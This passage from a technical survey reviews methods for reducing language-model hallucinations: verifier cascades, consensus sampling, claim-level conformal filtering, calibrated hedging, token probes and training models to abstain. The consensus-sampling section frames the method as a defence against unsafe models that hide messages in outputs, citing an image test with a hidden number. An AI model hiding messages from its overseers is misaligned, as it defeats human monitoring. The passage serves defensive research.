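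Without such a gap between good and bad drafts, extra checks help much less. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that when checks share some of their errors, the failure rate falls only as a power of the number of checks. For example, suppose the approval rates of wrong drafts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and a draft must pass ten checks in a row. One in 11 wrong drafts would pass, compared with one in 1,024 if the checks were independent and each approved 50% of wrong drafts.

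Taking a majority vote over repeated checks can even make a checker worse. Suppose a checker approves each right draft with probability 0.9. It approves 40% of wrong drafts with probability 0.7 each and never approves the rest. A single check therefore passes 90% of right drafts and 28% of wrong ones. A majority of three passes 97% of right drafts, a relative increase of 8%, and 31% of wrong ones, a relative increase of 12%. Iyengar proves that repeated checks lower the ceiling on accuracy exactly when they raise the pass rate of wrong drafts by a larger factor than that of right drafts, as they do here. In data from real language-model judges, the ceiling fell on the mathematics set MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, but not on the science set GPQA.

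### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the checkers with a comparison of probabilities. They designed the method for harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an image. It releases a draft only if several models could plausibly have written it. The developer chooses n models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum of R rounds. In each round:

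1. The system picks one model at random, and that model writes a draft y.
2. Every model computes the probability that it would have written y.
3. The system releases y with a probability equal to the acceptance ratio, which is the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all n.

If no draft passes in R rounds, the system abstains.

Suppose three models answer the question "Where was Barack Obama born?", and the developer assumes that two of them are safe. Models A and B favour Honolulu, and model C favours Chicago.

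| Answer | A | B | C | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Chicago | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

In each round, the system draws Honolulu with probability 0.60 and releases it in 75% of those cases, so it releases Honolulu with probability 0.45. It releases Chicago with probability 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15. Chicago therefore makes up 25% of the released answers, compared with 40% if the system picked a model at random. The chance that a round releases an answer is Z = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, which is 40% after one round, 16% after two and 6% after three.

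The bound on risk follows from the same multiplication. The average over all n models cancels, so the chance of drawing and releasing a given answer in one round equals the average of its s smallest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over any particular s models, including the safest ones. Over R rounds, therefore,

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

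If Chicago is the unsafe answer, the two safest models have an average risk of 0.15. With two rounds, the bound on the chance of answering Chicago is 0.30, and the actual chance is 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21. More rounds make abstention rarer but loosen the bound.

A bound of this kind is useful only if the safe models' risk is very small. In a talk on the method, Kalai (2025) notes that multiplying a 5% risk by ten leaves little protection. Wrong answers to factual questions are often more common than that, so the bound is of little use for them. The acceptance ratio can still help. If one model gives Portland a probability of 1, another does the same for Seattle and a third for Denver, the two smallest probabilities for each city are zero, and the system always abstains. But it releases a wrong answer if all three models have learned the same one.

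Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested consensus sampling on synthetic distributions of 64-bit strings and on images, but not on text from language models. In the image test, one of three sources hid a number in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released one of these pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the source that hid the number gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them stand out.

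Long text is harder because models differ in wording and punctuation. Two models' answers can contain the same facts while each model gives the other's sentences tiny probabilities, so the system would nearly always abstain. The models' probabilities overlap more on short factual answers and true-or-false verdicts. To increase the overlap on longer text, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir suggest having large models pass short hints to a small trusted model, which writes the answer. The method also requires computing the probability each model gives to text that another model wrote, which many commercial services don't allow.

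Reliable consensus sampling, a variant from December 2025, never abstains. It records the rejected drafts and their acceptance ratios (*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, 2025). After R failed rounds, it takes the drafts with the highest ratios and releases the one to which the most favourable models give the highest total probability. In simulations, safe models wrote 77% of its outputs, compared with 13% for the original method. But the original abstained 76% of the time, so it released something from an unsafe model in about 12% of cases, compared with 23% for the variant. The variant suits applications that must always answer, but it removes the option to abstain, which a system needs when the models have no good answer.

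### Changing something before the next draft

When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, a new draft is just another guess from the same distribution unless something changes between attempts. In the earlier example, suppose a document search raises the share of right drafts from 2% to 60%. With the same detector, a single new draft is then right and accepted 57% of the time, and wrong and accepted 4% of the time.

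*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Lian and Zhang, 2026) uses low confidence to decide when to search. The model first gives a provisional answer and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold chosen for that model on separate questions, the system retrieves five documents and asks the model again. Misleading documents can make a model confidently wrong, so the new answer needs checking too.

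If the model is unsure because the question is ambiguous, the system should ask the user what they mean. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two good answers, Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its response after seeing its own samples, a method they call Belief-Augmented Generation. The model answers the question ten times, then receives all ten answers in a new prompt with instructions to answer directly if they agree, ask a clarifying question if they reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if they contain conflicting facts. After the user clarifies, the system can repeat the process to decide whether to answer or abstain.

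Baan and colleagues tested six models on 1,832 questions from Google searches, with another model simulating the user. Without the method, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. With both rounds and the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40% to 64%, but only to 43% when it was given instructions without the samples. These accuracy figures exclude questions on which a model abstained, and for the Qwen models most of the gain came from abstaining.

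The models were poor at distinguishing ambiguous questions from gaps in their own knowledge. Of the questions for which they requested clarification, 55% to 64% were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. Sometimes they attributed their own conflicting guesses to an ambiguity that didn't exist. For example, when the samples named different actors for a role, the clarifying question might be which adaptation of the film the user meant, although there was only one. Sampling again after the user replies gives some protection, because the system can abstain if the new answers still conflict. Clarification reduced semantic entropy by 54% for Gemini-2.5-Flash but by only 1.7% for OLMo3-7B.

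Developers with access to the activations can also steer the next draft by adding a truth direction to them while the model writes. The best strength varies from question to question, so in *LITO*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) generate five answers at increasing strengths. A small neural network takes the activations behind all five and predicts which answers are accurate. The system returns the most confident answer predicted to be accurate, or replies "I have no comment" if none is.

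They score the result as √(truthfulness × accuracy), where truthfulness counts both right answers and refusals. For Llama2-Chat-7B, this score rose from 29.2 to 38.8 on a set of search questions, while the best single strength reached 31.7. On science questions, the same model gained less than one point. But refusals alone can raise this score. A model with 40% right and 60% wrong answers scores 40, and if it declines half of the questions it got wrong, it scores 53 with no more right answers than before.

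Backtracking discards only the last few tokens. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a probe scores the unfinished text after every token. If the probe detects an error, the system replaces the last few tokens with the most probable ones and continues. It can do this only a fixed number of times, such as four. Catching errors early can greatly reduce the number of tokens generated. For example, if a model writes 0 or 1 at random and the task requires ten zeros, redrawing whole strings takes 10,240 tokens on average, while a perfect check after each token reduces this to 20.

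Their probes were not perfect, and the gains were smaller. On 10,000 unusual prompts, a model trained to complete strings of brackets made about 180 errors with backtracking and 240 without it. When CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function, the share that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4% with backtracking, although the 66.0% figure had a standard error of about 4 points. Backtracking at random gave 66.3%, so any improvement came from the probe and not from rewriting itself. Backtracking only when the probe strongly indicated an error also helped, by saving the limited attempts for the clearest cases.

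On a long text, small errors by the probe can accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) presents a method that moves randomly back and forth through the unfinished text, and proves that this limits the accumulation. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse chains of steps in which an early mistake leaves no trace in later steps. Without checks, the model has to repeat each step more often as the chain gets longer. Perfect checks at every step remove this increase.

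These experiments tested brackets and code, where a wrong token breaks a rule. In a factual sentence, the error may be a name. If the model firmly associates Obama with Chicago, erasing "Chicago" and writing the most probable tokens will produce "Chicago" again.

### Selecting against a detector

Regenerating a statement until a detector approves it also selects for wrong statements that the detector mistakenly approves. The effect is strongest when a system writes many drafts and releases the one with the highest score. Suppose half of a model's drafts are right. The detector gives a high score to 70% of the right drafts and a low score to the rest. Of the wrong drafts, 90% get a low score, 8% get a high score, and 2% get a very high score because they contain a phrase that the detector learned to associate with truth.

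With one draft, the system is right 50% of the time. Choosing the best of five raises this to 80%. But with more drafts, at least one is more likely to contain the misleading phrase, and the system always picks that draft. Accuracy falls to 54% with 50 drafts and 33% with 100, although the top scores keep rising. Iyengar proves that, in general, as drafts are added, the accuracy of the top-scoring draft approaches that of drafts in the highest score band. More drafts therefore help in the long run only if the detector is most accurate at the top of its range. A loop with a very strict threshold and many tries has the same weakness.

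Steering along the direction that a probe uses for scoring directly raises the probe's score, whether or not the answer improves. The system therefore has to judge steered drafts with a different classifier, trained on steered answers, as in *LITO*.

The detector in the loop also can't measure how well the loop works, because it has approved every answer that the system releases. For this, the developer needs marked answers or a separate detector that never influences which draft the system chooses. Suppose the separate detector flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. If F is the share of released answers that it flags, the share that are wrong is

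(F − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

In the example at the start of this section, with unlimited tries on an unknown question, the detector in the loop would flag none of the released answers, while a detector outside the loop would flag 76% of them. From that 76%, the formula gives the correct error rate of 84%.

The studies above did not test a held-back detector, so the case for using one rests on reasoning alone. The estimate will be too low if both detectors make the same mistakes, so the held-back one should use different training data and preferably a different kind of signal, such as agreement among samples if the loop uses a probe. The developer also has to check the held-back detector's two rates on marked answers that the loop has released, because these contain more of the errors that are hard to detect. If the developer keeps adjusting the loop until the held-back detector flags fewer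 answers, the adjustments also select for errors that this detector misses, and the developer needs a new detector or a fresh set of marked answers.

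## Removing, weakening or marking single claims in a long answer

A system can score each claim in a long answer separately and remove, weaken or mark only the doubtful ones. Regenerating the whole answer because of one bad sentence also discards the good sentences, as does withholding it because of a low overall score. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, so a system that requires 80% confidence in the whole answer would withhold it, although on average 19 of the claims are true. For the whole answer to have a 95% chance of being right, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being true.

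### Splitting and scoring

In this section, a claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Paris is the capital of France and was founded in the 3rd century BC", which contains two claims. A language model usually splits the answer into claims. It also has to replace words such as "he" or "there" with names, so that each claim makes sense on its own. A detector then scores each claim, the system uses the scores to decide which claims to remove, weaken or mark, and a language model turns the result back into prose.

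Most of the confidence signals described earlier can be adapted to single claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. If the system has retrieved documents, it can also check whether they support the claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that a small model trained for this check did at least as well as large language models asked to rate each claim. They estimate that the small model needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, one of the models they compared it with.

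However, scoring single claims is hard. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested six scores based on token probabilities. For Mistral-7B, the best of these had an average precision of 0.36 at finding false claims, compared with 0.19 for random scores. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged over all thresholds.

### Removing claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, removes claims that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take a held-out set of answers whose claims have been marked true or false, and find the highest-scoring false claim in each answer. Only a threshold above that claim's score removes every false claim from the answer. They then use conformal prediction to set one threshold for all new answers. With a target of 80%, at least 80% of new answers should have no false claims left.

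They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three sets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Raising this share to 80% meant removing about half of all claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the system removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept the claims about his career. On search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from a little over 75%.

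Filtering removed more text in later tests with other models and scores. At the same 80% target, Rubashevskii and colleagues removed about 82% of the correct claims written by Mistral-7B and 81% of those by Gemma-3-12B. On average, fewer than five claims per answer remained.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured the loss at several targets for models that search for documents before answering. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on search questions (Natural Questions) and trivia (TriviaQA). "Fully supported" is the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim had support.

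| Target | Search: claims kept | Search: non-empty answers | Search: fully supported | Trivia: claims kept | Trivia: non-empty answers | Trivia: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| 85% | 30% | 46% | 74% | 69% | 85% | 86% |
| 90% | 20% | 32% | 74% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

An empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee because it contains no false claim. The method therefore met its 95% target, with 96% of its answers to the search questions counted as correct. But it removed all the text from 90% of the answers, and 28% of the rest still contained an unsupported claim. Developers should report results for non-empty answers separately.

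Filtering also emptied many of a newer model's answers. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), Rehman and Yeh let GPT-6 Luna decide when to search again. At the 95% target, 17% of its answers to search questions and 51% of its trivia answers had any text left after filtering. Of these remaining answers, 89% of the search answers and 96% of the trivia answers were fully supported. Before filtering, 65% of the search answers were fully supported.

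Both studies used only 60 questions per set, and each model judged its own claims. They also scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved documents. This test is crude because a claim such as "Paris was founded in the 3rd century BC" closely resembles a passage that gives a different date. A score that better separated true claims from false ones would allow a lower threshold and keep more of the text.

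A single threshold also works unevenly across topics. When Rubashevskii and colleagues aimed for 80% across eight topics combined, Gemma-3-12B reached 88% on films but only 65% on artworks. They then trained a small network to predict the right threshold for each question. The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points, without removing more text overall.

The guarantee fails if the new claims differ from those used to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to the answers of smaller models. Factuality could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Factuality also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the held-out set used to set the thresholds restored the target but left many more answers empty.

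### How removal can mislead

Removing claims from an answer can make it misleading even if the remaining claims are true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed a blues musician, a politician, a footballer and a screenwriter, and added that it was unclear which one the user meant. After filtering, Mohri and Hashimoto's system returned only a short biography of the musician, Sleepy John Estes, so the reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous. Removing an exception can do more harm. Suppose a model writes that a drug is safe for adults but dangerous with alcohol. If the second claim has a low score, the system would keep only the claim that the drug is safe. It would be safer to treat a claim and its exceptions as one unit and to check the merged text again.

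Claims can also depend on one another. In another of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 calculated i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It said that each term equals i and concluded that the sum is 3i. But i⁻²⁵ is −i, so the sum is i. A filter that scores each step separately could delete the false step and keep the conclusion that depends on it.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method called coherent factuality. It represents the claims as a graph, with arrows from each claim to those that follow from it, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. For example, if the method removes the claim that i⁻²⁵ = i, it also removes the result 3i that was derived from it. The method requires information about which claims depend on which, and this may not be available in practice.

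### Replacing a precise claim with a vaguer one

If a model is unsure of a date or a place, it may still be sure of the decade or the country. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use this to weaken a claim instead of removing it:

1. The model answers a question 100 times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
2. The system starts with the most common answer and adds the others, nearest in meaning first, until the set covers a chosen share of the samples.
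3. A language model writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.
4. Marked questions show how large the share has to be to keep the error rate below a limit.

Suppose a model dates Brexit to 2020 in 45 of 100 samples, to 2016 in 30 and to 2019 in 25. If the set of years has to cover 70% of the samples, the system starts with 2020, adds 2019 and writes "in 2019 or 2020". It adds 2019 before the more common 2016 because no natural phrase covers 2016 and 2020 but leaves out 2019.

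Llama-3-8B wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. A larger set of answers produced "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which was also wrong. A still larger set produced "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which was right.

On SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen because GPT-4 found them difficult, vaguer answers gave this small model a higher share of true answers than GPT-4o, which gets 38% right. Vaguer answers also did much better than abstaining on the questions where the model's samples agreed least. But any relevant answer consistent with the truth counted as true. A model that favours Los Angeles as the largest US city could answer "a coastal city" and be marked right, because New York is also on the coast, but the user would still not know which city it is. Jiang and colleagues also found that the answers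 contained steadily less information as they became vaguer.

Weakening a claim is most useful for dates, quantities and places, where a rough answer may be enough. Like other methods based on sampling, it doesn't help when a model repeats the same error in every sample, because the claim then stays as precise as before.

The full procedure needs 100 samples and several further requests per question, so Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,800 of the rewrites it produced. The trained model weakened single claims from biographies directly and raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Without this training, the same model did not reliably adjust its claims to the requested level of confidence.

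### Matching the wording to the doubt

A system can also keep a claim and change how sure the claim sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in a model's activations that controls this. They had another language model rate how unsure each answer sounded, then subtracted the average activations for questions with assured answers from the average for questions with hedged ones. Adding this vector to the activations made answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction found on one set of questions also worked on two others.

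How unsure an answer sounded often differed from how unsure the model was, as measured by semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on trivia but only 0.05 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Ji and colleagues therefore steer the wording towards the semantic entropy, in answers that a detector has flagged as probably wrong:

h ← h + αr, with α = SU − VU

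Here h is the activation vector, SU is the semantic entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1, and VU is how unsure the answer sounds. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.2, α is 0.6. Negative values of α are set to zero, so the method can only add doubt, and an upper limit on α prevents very large changes to h.

The table gives the average share of each kind of response over three sets of questions, before and after steering.

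| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 22% | 0% → 3% | 19% → 28% | 49% → 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% → 29% | 0% → 6% | 8% → 21% | 45% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% → 35% | 0% → 9% | 16% → 22% | 36% → 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30% → 24% | 0% → 4% | 6% → 10% | 64% → 63% |

Pushing the models in the direction that Ji and colleagues found reduced confident errors in all four, with little loss of right answers. But in three of them, refusals rose by more than hedged errors did, so much of the effect came from abstention rather than more careful wording. Part of the effect was also not specific to that direction. On search questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B in random directions reduced confident errors from 40% to 35%, while pushing it in the direction they found reduced them to 26%.

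Their answers were only a sentence long. The method steers every token of an answer equally, so in a long answer it would probably make well-supported claims sound doubtful along with the rest. Steering claims individually would require a separate α for each one.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead rewrite the finished text, which doesn't require access to activations. They first built a list of hedging phrases and had three small language models, standing in for readers, estimate how much confidence each phrase conveys. Readers may disagree about a word such as "probably", so the list records the spread of the estimates as well as their average. The system then corrects the model's confidence μ using marked answers:

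logit(μ′) = w × logit(μ) + b

where logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ / (1 − μ), and w and b are fitted to the marked answers. If w is 0.5 and b is 0, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The system looks up the five phrases that best match the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with their help.

When confidence was measured by how many of 20 sampled answers shared the most common meaning, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. It worked better than either asking the model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the confidence figures without the phrases. However, the three models that estimated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers, so human readers might see less improvement, although Yeh and colleagues did check these models against human ratings.

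A well-calibrated system can still hedge every claim, because even a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. If the original confidence is unrelated to which claims are true, the fitted w is about 0 and the system gives every claim the same hedge. A developer should therefore also measure AUROC on the rewritten claims, to check whether the false ones are worded less confidently than the true ones.

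### Scoring tokens during writing

An answer usually can't be split into claims until it is finished. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. They trained the probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have a clear beginning and end in the text.

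To get training data, Obeso and colleagues wrote over 20,000 prompts that ask for detailed answers about science, famous people, publications and court cases. Several open models answered a selection of them. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in the answers, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test on text with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities, so the labels are noisy.

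A false entity often covers several tokens, and not all of them are wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the last two digits. The probe is therefore trained to give a high score to at least one token in a false entity and a low score to every token in a true one. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe and a stronger version that adds LoRA adapters to the language model. The adapters can change the model's writing, but a penalty on such changes kept its general performance about the same, with little loss in detection.

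The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench and MATH were not in the training data.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

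The probes had their largest advantage on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long ones. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, token entropy scored higher than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 vs. 0.92).

Probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text written by other models, with scores usually differing by no more than 0.02 to 0.04. So the probes must rely largely on something other than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, perhaps on the kinds of detail that models tend to make up.

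Even the best probe misses many errors. On LongFact, it caught 72% of the false entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the true ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them false, it would flag about 14 false entities and 8 true ones, and miss about 6 false ones. It can also miss errors in how real things are related. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris", the person and the city both exist, so there is no invented entity to flag.

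Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to decide when the model should abstain on SimpleQA. The system stopped the model and replied "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without this check, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but substantially reducing errors also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical.

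Highlighting doubtful words instead of removing them keeps the text complete, including its exceptions and intermediate steps. False alarms then do less damage, because the reader can still see the marked details and check them. Whether highlighting prevents harm depends on how readers respond to the marks.

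## Training the model to abstain

Most of the methods described so far leave the language model unchanged and check what it writes. A developer can also train the model to reply "I don't know" when it is unsure. The model usually has to unlearn guessing, because ordinary training and testing reward it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that under this rule a model should never abstain. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. For example, even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

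Suppose two models correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets three of them right. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, with a score of 73 to 70, although it gave 27 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change much as long as the main tests reward guessing. They want the main tests to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, in line with the penalty rule described earlier.

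They also explain why a model makes such errors before anyone tests it. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a text that mentions it. The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates the share that the data leave out. If that share is 20%, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", avoids these errors, but it is not a calibrated model of its training text.

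The theory has limits. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training data contain only valid ones. It also treats all errors as equally bad, as its authors acknowledge.

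A more serious objection is that the argument proves only that a model trying to maximize its score should guess, not that benchmarks made real models guess. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical". There is some experimental support, however. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an earlier experiment in which they trained three open models with each of two rewards. One gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and the other penalized errors. On a test that penalized errors, every model scored higher when trained with the second reward, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question across both sets of questions. The reward used in training therefore matters a great deal, whether or not developers choose it with benchmarks in mind.

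### Fine-tuning on sorted questions

R-Tuning, an early method, teaches a model to abstain by example. The model first answers a set of questions with known answers. The developer then fine-tunes it to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on those it got wrong. The developer has to label the questions again for each model, because labels made for a weak model would train a stronger one to express uncertainty about questions it can answer.

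Abstention learned in this way often fails to carry over to new subjects, and later fine-tuning can erode it, according to earlier findings cited by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. In their own experiment, they estimated which examples in a fine-tuning set had the most influence on abstention. One asked for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*. They then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and rewriting the answers in 2.5% of the data was enough to change abstention.

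Rewriting the answers in the influential examples as variations on "I don't know" made the models abstain more often on questions that nobody can answer, and rewriting them as definite answers made the models abstain less. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight, without changing their answers, had weak and inconsistent effects. But the researchers rewrote the answers without checking which questions the models could answer, so the change in abstention did not depend on teaching the models the limits of their knowledge.

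### Reinforced Hesitation

Many reasoning models learn from problems with answers that a program can check. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, change it as follows and call the result Reinforced Hesitation:

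- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −λ

By the cost rule, when the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 10, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 91%. An answer in the wrong format gets a penalty of 0.5λ.

The first experiment used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle has five to seven characters, and the model must work out who is which. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, once for each of six values of the penalty λ, and tested it on 10,000 others. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and gave wrong answers to fewer than 2% of all puzzles. With λ = 10, over 99% of the answers it gave were right. With λ = 20, it abstained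 on every puzzle.

Training with λ = 10 nearly ended the same way. After 80 steps, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, this fell to 10%, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. A developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

The researchers then trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. The table gives the results for three penalties. The last two columns show how many points each model would score per 100 problems if it lost 1 point or 10 points for each error.

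| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points, error costs 1 | Points, error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

The penalty of 1 removes almost half of the errors and loses only one right answer in 100 problems. The penalty of 10 causes a lot of over-abstention. If it changed only which problems the model answers, the model would otherwise have solved about three quarters of the problems it abstained on. Abstaining can still be the right choice if an error loses 10 points, because a 75% chance of being right is below the 91% needed to justify answering.

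No single model was best at every penalty, so a developer has to choose the penalty for an error before training. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

A system can also ask the separate models in turn, starting with the most cautious, and return the first answer it gets. On MATH, this solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.6 requests, but the other 10.0% got wrong answers. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone. Asking one model again after it abstains gives it more chances to produce a wrong answer, as does any loop that regenerates answers. On the puzzles, allowing up to 64 tries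 raised the λ = 1 model's right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also raised wrong or malformed answers from about 3% to 7%.

The method needs answers that a program can check exactly. It also worked on multiple-choice medical questions, including a set held out from training, but the researchers did not test it on biographies or other long factual text.

### Training or a separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with leaving it unchanged and choosing which of its answers to release. They tested both methods on Qwen3-14B with short factual questions. At a threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points and an abstention scored 0. At t = 0.85, for example, a right answer earned 0.15 points and a wrong one lost 0.85.

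For the first approach, they trained four variants by reinforcement learning. For the second, they tried two ways of scoring the original model's answers. One, a calibrated filter, used the model's P(True) for its own answer, which they calibrated on 500 marked answers. The other, a learned selector, was a LoRA adapter that they trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict which ones were right, then calibrated in the same way.

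The table gives averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, that the researchers had not used in the reinforcement learning. Scores are points per 100 questions, and always abstaining would score 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | TriviaQA: score | Natural Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
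| Best variant from reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 20% | 23% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | +4.2 | −1.2 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. Fitting a new correction to P(True) with the same 8,000 marked answers brought no improvement, so the gain came from learning a new score. But on Natural Questions, where neither method was recalibrated, both did worse than a system that never answers.

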